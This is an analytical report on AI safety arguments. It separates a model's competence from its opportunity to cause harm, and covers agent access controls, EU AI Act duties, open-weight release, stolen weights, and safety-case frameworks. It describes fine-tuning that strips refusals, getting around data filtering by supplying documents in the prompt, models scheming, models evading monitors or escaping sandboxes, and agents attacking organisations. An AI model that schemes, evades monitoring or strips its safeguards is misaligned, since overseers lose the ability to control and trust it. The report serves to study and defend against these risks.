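Third-party agent software can remove the supplier's control altogether. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. The user picks the tools and permissions, no administrator can refuse them, and the requests may look to the model provider like any other customer's. Chen and colleagues use OpenClaw as an example of open deployment, though they did not verify how it works internally. They note that a failure that first appears while an agent is running may come from permissions someone granted during setup. Staufer and colleagues cite a February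 2026 article in The Decoder about malicious "skills", or add-ons, that delivered malware through OpenClaw.

### What the makers of agents disclose

The AI Agent Index covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five operate web browsers and thirteen automate work for businesses. To qualify, an agent had to be able to change things in its environment and make at least three tool calls by itself. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

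Almost all of these products rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Staufer and colleagues warn that a fault in one family could affect many products, but also note that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. This makes it much easier to assess competence than opportunity. A good test of how well a GPT model writes false invoices is useful to every company that builds on that model, but somebody has to check the model's access to email separately in each product, and often in each office.

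Agent makers publish little that would help with those checks. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information about safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases (56%). Information was missing most often for business agents (66%) and least often for chat applications (44%). For 25 of the agents, they found no results from the maker's own safety tests. They count only four agents with a *system card*, a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the number as two.) For nine agents, they found no documented guardrails.

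These figures measure what companies disclosed, not how safe the agents are. Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the agents, so a company may have done safety work that it never published. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A customer who wants to know what an agent can reach will therefore often have to ask its maker or try it.

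The operators of websites that agents visit know even less. They could deny an agent access if they could recognise it, but only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details that a website can check. Six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

### What a provider can do about its customers

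Model providers can set conditions of use even when they can't see what customers connect to their models. Some of these conditions give more assurance than others that a model lacks the opportunity to cause harm.

Usage terms are the weakest control, because a customer can ignore them. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, it broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that another of his companies, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI and Musk were opponents in court, so this is one side's account.

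Monitoring can reveal that a customer has a dangerous tool if the model tries to use it and the text makes its purpose clear. But monitoring can't rule out such a tool, because the customer may have given it a harmless name or may connect it later.

Tiered access, as with Claude Mythos 5, limits who can use a model through the provider's service, but it doesn't limit what vetted customers connect the model to.

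A provider can learn more by controlling where the model runs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a contract with the US defence department under which OpenAI deploys its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It doesn't put the models on *edge devices*, meaning hardware in the field, where it thinks they could be used in autonomous lethal weapons. If OpenAI keeps to this arrangement, its models can't run aboard a drone that has lost contact with the network. A cloud model could still send instructions to a connected drone, so OpenAI has to rely on its other safeguards to prevent that.

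A model developer's last resort is to cut a customer off. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought, and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI gave the acquisition as its reason, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI did not claim that Cursor had given a model dangerous access.

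OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. When the deadline arrived, the company extended it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement includes stronger protections on how customers can use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that almost nothing is known about those protections, so outsiders can't judge whether they limit any agent's access.

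The episode still shows that a provider can reserve the right to withdraw its models and begin to exercise that right. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, for the sake of developers. That would be far too slow to stop an agent already sending false invoices, but a provider can block an account much faster, as Anthropic did with the scientists it suspected of weapons work.

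If OpenAI had cut Cursor off, developers could still have used OpenAI's models in the editor with their own *API keys*, the codes that identify a paying customer, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its user traffic. Cursor had also built its own model on Kimi K2.5, whose parameters a Chinese laboratory had published, as UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports. When a provider withdraws its model, the product loses that model's competence but keeps its tools and permissions, which the next model can use.

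### Who has which duties under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act divides legal duties between companies that provide models and companies that build on them. Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a *general-purpose* model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to give documentation to companies that intend to build it into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own obligations.

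Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. A company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider generally must still cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system generally must agree in writing with its provider on what information and technical access they will give.

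Under both articles, information about the model mostly goes from the companies that supply it to those that build on it. Neither article requires a downstream provider to tell the model provider which tools it has connected to the model.

The Act also left open when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a model provider itself, as Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing power as training the original.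 If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

A modifier may not know the original model's training compute or be able to estimate it. For such cases, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives substitute thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The new provider's duties usually cover only the modification, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that someone who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must meet all the obligations for such models. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose own further training never produces a new model for these purposes, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

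Here is how the rules would probably apply if the firm changed its office assistant.

| Change | Does the firm become a model provider? | Does it become the provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a mail connector | No, because it does no training | Not if the purpose stays the same |
| It fine-tunes the model with 1% of the original computing power | Not by the indicative test | Not if the purpose stays the same |
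| It retrains the model with 40% of the original computing power | Yes | Not if the purpose stays the same |
| It uses the assistant to rank job applicants | No | Probably |
| It lets a high-risk recruitment system reject applicants without human approval | No | Possibly, if the original provider hadn't planned for this and the change affects compliance |

Adding tools can therefore shift responsibility for a system but not, on its own, for the model. This fits Sharkey and colleagues' terms, because a connector doesn't change the model's absolute capabilities. But it also means that the mail connector, which raised the risk twenty-five-fold in the earlier arithmetic, would probably give the firm no new duties under either set of rules, though laws on fraud and data protection would still apply.

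The computing threshold can also miss changes in competence. The training method that Sharkey and colleagues cite used less than a thirtieth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, but a company that relied on it would assume it had no new duties.

### Who should judge the access?

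There is a strong case for leaving decisions about access to the *integrators*, the companies that build a model into a product or a workplace. Staufer and colleagues argue that tests of an agent depend on which tools it has and how much it may do on its own, and a model provider often doesn't know either. A provider with thousands of customers can't be expected to know that a clerk at one of them pays any invoice that appears in a certain folder. That customer can find out by asking, and can disconnect the model from the folder the same day.

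Integrators often know little about the model's competence. Staufer and colleagues note that a business deploying a Breeze agent can't inspect the behaviour of the underlying model. HubSpot's software also selects the model automatically, so a customer who was relying on the agent's lack of skill might not notice when a better model replaced the old one. Platforms for building agents generally make guardrails optional, so integrators decide whether to use them, often with little knowledge of what the model can do.

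Model providers and integrators could each share some information the other lacks. Providers could report which tools raised a model's scores on dangerous tasks, and warn integrators before replacing the model. Integrators could tell providers about the riskiest connections between the model and their internal systems, though many would be reluctant to describe those systems to an outside company.

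An integrator without such help can still set permissions as if the model were highly competent. The firm could configure its mail server to let the assistant write only to existing customers, and send them only invoices that the firm's accounting software had issued. That would block an invented invoice however well the model wrote it, but the assistant would need somebody's help to write to a new customer.

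## What is left of the argument when a model's weights are public?

The firm can limit whom its office assistant writes to because the firm runs the mail server, and a model provider can block an account because every request passes through its API. Both controls depend on someone other than the user running part of the system. If the provider publishes the model's *weights* (its trained parameters), one person can act as model provider, supplier, firm and employee at once.

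### What publication removes

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Suppose the assistant's model is one, and a fraudster downloads it. The firm's product lacks a mail connector, but he can write his own harness and connect it to his own mail server. The provider's filters and the supplier's standing instructions are part of their own software, so he never receives them. Refusal training does come with the weights, but he can undo it with a little further training or download a version that somebody else has already modified to remove it. He can also train the model on stolen invoices until it writes better ones. If he uses his own computers, nobody else sees his requests or counts his attempts, and he has no account to close.

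The provider can't take the model back when it learns of the fraud. It can delete its download page, but existing copies still work and people can keep copying them. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a company that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but it can't undo a release. A repair reaches only the people who choose to install it, so it won't stop the fraudster.

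The claim that a model lacks the opportunity to cause harm can still hold for one installation. If the firm runs the downloaded model on its own server with no route to the mail system, that copy can't send mail, no matter who else has the weights. But the developer can no longer make this claim about the model in general, because it controls only its own copies.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a hosted model's weights removes its restrictions, just as publishing them does. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that closed deployments keep a model's weights secure and allow monitors and filters on its inputs and outputs. A thief can run the model without those monitors and filters, and vetting customers doesn't help because the thief doesn't get access as a customer.

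Someone who steals a model's weights may keep them private, so fewer people can misuse the model than if the developer had published them. But the developer may not know about the theft and may keep citing its filters as evidence of safety. Withdrawing the product would cut off honest customers but wouldn't prevent the thief from running the stolen copy.

Any lack-of-opportunity claim about a hosted model depends partly on the developer keeping the weights secure. Suppose a developer puts the chance of theft at 5% a year. The chance of at least one theft over three years is then about 14% (1 − 0.95³), so an argument that relies entirely on hosting can't justify more than about 86% confidence for that period. A claim that the model is unable to do the harm would still hold after a theft, provided that the developer had tested what a thief could train the model to do.

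### What still limits an attacker

Some obstacles remain because they did not come from the developer or its software. One is the difficulty of running a very large model. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers.

This obstacle may not last long. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the leading models' performance within a year or less. People can also rent a large model from a hosting company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that a single long attempt at one of its simulated networks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with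 DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, and $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6. A hosting company can monitor its customers and refuse some, which restores a little of the lost control, but a refused customer can try another company.

Expertise is an even weaker barrier, because only one person needs to have it. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download.

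Scarce materials and restricted access are more durable limits. Someone who has a model's weights still needs a laboratory and materials to make a biological weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence is dangerous, whichever model the customer used. A customer who phones the finance director before paying an unusual invoice is protected against fraud committed with any model, including a stolen one.

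These are still lack-of-opportunity claims, but the developer can't ensure that they stay true. To support them, it would need evidence about DNA suppliers or customers' payment habits, and it couldn't fix the problem if those changed. These outside conditions also protect some targets better than others. An attack on a computer network needs few physical materials, and the target may already be reachable over the internet, so publishing the weights probably removes more of the protection against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

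### A framework for open release

Tse and colleagues' framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. It adapts an earlier framework, many of whose safeguards assumed that the developer could control access, monitor use and withdraw a model. It judges the risk of a release on four dimensions:

- *deployment environment*, the setting in which the model runs, including any rules and oversight
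- *threat source*, the people, errors or misaligned behaviour that could bring about harm
- *enabling capability*, the abilities that make a particular harm possible
- *societal resilience*, how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable once hospitals have better defences.

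The framework treats capability differently for open and closed models. A provider that hosts a closed model can assess it as customers will use it, with refusals, instructions and monitoring in place. The publisher of an open model has to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, which is close to the standard for an inability claim. This is because anyone can use the published model, from ordinary users to teams with a developer's resources, and the publisher can't exclude any of them.

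Tse and colleagues also conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The earlier arithmetic shows why. Suppose a firm accepts a 0.02 chance of harm and assumes that somebody will certainly attempt it. The firm can tolerate a competence of 0.2 if hosting limits opportunity to 0.1, but only 0.02 if publication raises opportunity to 1. The framework gives no such figures and recommends a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, so two developers could follow it honestly and set very different thresholds.

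The framework sorts models into zones by risk. Developers should publish a model in full only if the risk would be acceptable even after other people had maliciously modified it. They should restrict access to riskier models or release them in stages, and suspend the release of the most dangerous. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners examined it first, then access was broadened, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The early stages limited who had the opportunity to misuse the model, but that protection ended once the weights were public.

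The framework lists misuse and accidents as risks but leaves out loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. They still adopt the earlier framework's limits on loss-of-control risk.

This omission is partly defensible. Six of the eight pathways in Anthropic's sabotage report mainly concern a developer's own research and computers, which publishing the weights hardly affects, and the agents that attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026 were running closed models. But the lack of evidence of harm from open models is less reassuring when, according to the framework, developers can't observe what happens to these models after release. Nobody can pause every copy of an open model, as a developer can with a model it hosts, and an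 open model wouldn't have to steal its own weights to operate outside its developer's control.

Z.AI has a commercial interest in rules that allow open release. The lower thresholds go against that interest, so they are more persuasive than the omission.

### Testing the worst version of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company published its weights in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build an equally good model from scratch.

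They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag exercises with access to a browser and security tools.

The released model's scores could have been misleading. On one test of written questions about biological threats, the model scored 0 because it refused to answer, but the retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

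The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI o3, an earlier closed model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could significantly help novices create known biological threats.

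The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75% on the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that the risk of detection would probably deter the attacker on a live system.

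OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. This inability claim is better supported than one based only on the model as released. Like any such claim, it is limited by how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues used simple harnesses and fairly small collections of training problems, and they say an attacker might get stronger results with better harnesses or further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

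Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models to see how much danger its release would add. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The retrained version of gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models, but they hadn't retrained the other models in the same way, so they underestimated those models' worst-case abilities.

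The reassurance about gpt-oss-120b doesn't extend to newer models. Kimi K2.6, an open model released eight months later, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If an attacker can remove any safeguard that a developer adds after training, the developer might do better never to train the model on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this form of stunting by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text. For others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, and the strictest filter discarded about 8.4% of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

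Harmless questions served as a proxy for the models' knowledge of dangerous biology. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The experimenters then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words). O'Brien and colleagues say that earlier safeguards, added after training, have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the older safeguards.

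Supplying the information in the prompt got around the filter. The experimenters wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A second safeguard, *circuit breaking*, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer, but no model resisted an attacker who combined further training with the summaries.

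If the dangerous facts are easy to find, filtering them out of the training data supports only a claim about opportunity, because an open model's user can supply the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a user could also read the documents without the model, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the user can't understand the documents and the model can explain them. In a hosted model, the ability to use supplied documents can be useful, because a provider could give trusted customers access to a library of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

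These results may not hold for the largest models or for attackers with the most resources. Each training attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the computing available to the attacker in OpenAI's study. The questions also tested factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out a project. And partial filtering may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

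### How long does it help to keep a model closed?

Restricting a closed model protects against misuse only until attackers can download something equally good. Several estimates from 2026 suggest how long that takes.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 on short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
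| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, and so overstated the gap, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. However, *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of public and private benchmarks, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

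A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to about 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cybersecurity when it came out, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

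Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 with restricted access. If AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months applied to it, an open model would have matched it between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this because its estimate couldn't show whether open models would make the same large jump as Mythos Preview. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in July that no open model was close to Mythos at turning suspected flaws into working attacks on a large scale, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

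By late October, Epoch AI was reporting that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders therefore have less time to deliver a repair once they have published it. The result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos, because a published fix reveals where the flaw is.

In November, Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* described a test by the evaluation company Vals. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives on simulated company networks, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73%. In the harder of the two scenarios, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21.

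On these figures, restricting a new closed model gives defenders several months. AISI calls this preparation time, and it is valuable only if defenders use it to find and repair flaws. Keeping the model restricted for much longer adds little protection against people who can download an equivalent, although it may still help with the hardest tasks, where open models seem to lag further behind. If developers of open models delay their releases, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, the lag may grow.

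The lag doesn't limit the value of restrictions against misalignment in this way. If a closed model might misuse its access to a company's systems, that danger doesn't fall when somebody publishes an equally capable model elsewhere, so the company still has a reason to restrict what its own model can reach.

### The case for openness

A firm that runs an open model can keep confidential documents on its own computers, adapt the model to its work and often save money. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models. As AISI notes, a provider can't change or withdraw an open model that a customer already runs. This also helps the firm's safety argument, because the model stays the same until the firm changes it.

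Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and check its developer's claims, which they often can't do through an API. They can also test a claim that the model is unable to do something by training it further, as any serious claim of that kind requires. Tse and colleagues add that open models prevent a few companies and countries from controlling AI and let people adapt it to neglected languages.

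People disagree most about defence. According to Cybernews, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company relied on open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. Restrictions meant to deny attackers an opportunity had therefore hindered a defender. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He replies that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a criminal gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

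Another argument is that one more open model makes little difference if people can already download one that is just as good. OpenAI relied partly on this when it published gpt-oss. The argument is fair for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any of them being a clear step up. For example, ten releases that each raise the best open score by two points raise it by twenty points in total.

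## How do safety cases and developers' safety frameworks treat the two claims?

When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it argued mainly that the model was too weak to be dangerous even after hostile retraining. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can make more arguments, which it sets out in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that engineers in safety-critical industries have written safety cases for decades. A good safety case covers a system from development until after deployment. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are standing policies that specify which results require the company to add safeguards or stop.

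### Building the case

Clymer and colleagues divide making a safety case into six steps. The developer describes everything it plans to deploy, including ordinary software and the people who review flagged outputs. It replaces "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes that must not occur, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into subsystems, argues that none is likely to cause one of those outcomes alone, and considers what they might do together. For the office assistant, one such combination is the assistant and a program that pays any invoice in a certain folder.

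Claims about access can easily end up among a safety case's assumptions, which the developer settles before analysing how the AI behaves. Clymer and colleagues give as examples the assumptions that the weights are secure and that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will obey the terms of service. If the engineers list "no route to the mail server" as an assumption and fill the rest of the document with tests of the AI's writing, a reviewer may spend all her time on the tests.

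Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator weigh it against the safety case as a court would. The idea comes from Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which proposed risk cases so that evaluators would concentrate on finding possible failures. A risk case is especially useful for testing lack-of-opportunity claims, because the people who wrote an inventory are badly placed to notice what they left out.

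The regulator also needs to decide how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% limit on the chance of catastrophe during the deployment window, with lower limits for worse outcomes.

### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues explain four types of safety argument by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. He may be an infant who can't walk yet (*inability*), he may be in jail (*control*), or he may be a person who doesn't steal (*trustworthiness*). Or the head of the security service may say the diamond is secure, and the evaluator may take her word for it (*deference*).

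A trustworthiness argument concerns propensity. The developer shows that a model behaves well in tests and argues that it will continue to do so in deployment. But a model might behave well only because it has seen no promising opportunity to do otherwise, so limits on access can hide a bad propensity. An assistant that has never had a mail connector has had no chance to misuse one, so its clean record is poor evidence of what it would do with one.

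Deference means relying on AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought existing systems fell far short of this. The evaluator would still need to know the reason for an adviser's verdict to tell when the advice was out of date. If the adviser had approved the office assistant because it lacked a connector, the firm should ask again before adding one.

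Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference as systems become more powerful. The types can also support each other. One of Anthropic's early rules required it to take particular measures to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. Clymer and colleagues suggest a short argument that could justify the rule:

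the model is likely to be safe if (it cannot replicate by itself) or (its weights are secure and its actions on the server are well monitored)

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the model can't replicate, 95% confident that the weights are secure and 95% confident that the monitoring works. If these are independent, there is about a 90% chance that both safeguards hold, and about a 99% chance that either both safeguards hold or the model can't replicate. The 99% figure would probably be lower in practice, because a model that can copy itself across the internet is also more likely to get past its monitors.

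### Denying a means and supervising its use

Clymer and colleagues' control type includes isolating a system, which is like keeping a robber in a cell where he can't reach the diamond. It also includes monitoring the system and filtering its inputs and outputs, which is like posting a guard who may stop a robber within reach of the diamond. Their description of isolation combines both approaches, because the sandbox leaves a small number of well-monitored channels open.

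Denial and supervision fail in different ways. If the office assistant has a mail connector and a filter that stops 99% of false invoices, about 100 out of ten thousand will get through. If it has no connector, none will get through unless the engineers have overlooked another route, in which case all ten thousand might. The engineers can estimate the filter's error rate by testing it on many sample invoices, but this won't reveal an overlooked route. To find one, they have to check the inventory and the running system.

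Both measures depend on the weights being secure, which an inability argument doesn't have to assume. If a second AI model does the supervising, Clymer and colleagues say that the developer also needs a trustworthiness argument for that model. Leaving out a connector doesn't require such an argument, because it involves no second model that the assistant could persuade to cooperate.

The developer must also show that users and AI systems can't evade the restrictions. Its red team has some advantages, since it knows the defences, can try repeatedly and can use other AI systems. Clymer and colleagues doubt that these advantages would be enough against systems that can produce plans the red team wouldn't consider.

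### Models with hidden goals

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, leave misuse aside and consider models that *scheme*, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue aims their developers did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

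With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the formula gives 0.001, or 0.1%. Balesni and colleagues use it to organise the argument and warn that actual estimates made now would very likely be miscalibrated.

A *scheming inability* argument lowers P(can scheme) on the grounds that the model can't reason well enough about its situation to deceive anyone strategically. Arguments from *alignment* lower P(will scheme, if it can), but Balesni and colleagues would use them only as support, since researchers don't agree on how to make a strong one. The remaining factor is lower if the model couldn't cause the harm even if nobody tried to prevent it (*harm inability*), or if safeguards would stop it (*harm control*).

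Balesni and colleagues allow a claim of harm inability to be "limited to a given deployment setting", so it can cover a model that has the competence to cause harm but no opportunity to do so. Their example is a superhumanly persuasive model that only classifies things and has no scratchpad for writing out its reasoning.

The boundary between harm inability and harm control therefore depends on whether anyone is trying to prevent the harm. Suppose one firm leaves the mail connector out of its assistant because nobody asked for it, and another leaves it out to prevent fraud. By these definitions, the first firm could argue harm inability and the second would have to argue harm control, although the products are identical and adding the connector would undermine both arguments. The distinction does help show whether anyone is responsible for keeping the limit in place. At the first firm, the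 sales team might request a connector without anyone objecting.

Balesni and colleagues note that missing affordances support an inability claim less strongly as systems get better at acquiring them. Facts about how a model was built can be more durable evidence. Their example is GPT-2, whose architecture and training data show that it can't process audio.

Balesni and colleagues also include a premise about incentives. They note that red team members who own shares in the developer may not want to find a flaw that delays a release, and they suggest paying members for the flaws they find and including outsiders on the team. They make this point about control arguments, but a team testing for inability could have the same reason to stop looking too soon.

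### Can a refusal show incapacity?

Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods, come closer to separating opportunity from competence. They divide claims about limited capabilities into *control-based* ones, which depend on the system's design or configuration, and *intrinsic* ones, which depend on the model itself. For example, "The assistant cannot connect to outside databases" is a control-based claim. A refusal is control-based if it comes from a filter around the model, but intrinsic if it comes from the model's training.

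Their model of an intrinsic argument starts from the claim that a system is incapable of causing serious harm, "regardless of how it is modified or used". They support this claim by stating that training makes the system refuse disallowed requests across the tested scenarios.

That evidence doesn't support the claim, which applies to every use of the model and of modified versions of it, because the tests cover only some uses. For example, when further training removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals, the model kept its general abilities.

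The classification has some merit. If a user can't modify a hosted model and no prompt will get around its refusals, he gets no more help than an incapable model would give him. He lacks an opportunity, even though the model keeps its competence. Lee and colleagues also intend their categories to overlap. But the claim should then be that users of the unmodified model can't obtain dangerous help by any method the testers tried. This claim depends on secure weights and restrictions on fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues' example of a control argument includes similar premises, that nobody will modify the system to release its dangerous capabilities or steal its weights.

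They also offer, as an example of deductive reasoning, the inference that a system without external network access can't leak sensitive data. This is valid only with the added premise that no person or other program carries the system's output outside. The office assistant, for example, could display a confidential figure to an employee, who could then email it to a competitor.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

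The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates competence from opportunity more clearly than any of these academic schemes. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve AI. In each field, OpenAI defines a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development.

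These thresholds mostly concern competence. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolding. It may also fine-tune the model if it plans to publish the weights. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

Some thresholds assume that the model has suitable tools. For example, OpenAI says a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by using tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human intervention. The self-improvement thresholds partly measure effects on a workplace, which depend on how the company uses the model as well as on how good the model is. A model reaches High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

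OpenAI considers restrictions on access after a model reaches a threshold, when it writes a Safeguards Report for the planned deployment. The safeguards it lists for malicious users differ from those for misaligned models. For a misaligned model, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability", which means that the model can't carry out tasks by itself, separately from "system architecture", which means that it lacks the output channels, permissions or persistence it would need. OpenAI lists human and AI oversight separately from both, so it distinguishes denying a model access from supervising it, whereas Clymer and colleagues combine the two.

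OpenAI would support a claim that a model lacks autonomous capability by testing it on long, unsupervised tasks. To support a claim about system architecture, it would attack the restrictions on the model and run "canary evaluations", which check whether the model can break through weaker versions of its controls. If the model defeats a weak sandbox, OpenAI learns that its safety margin is shrinking before the model can defeat the real one.

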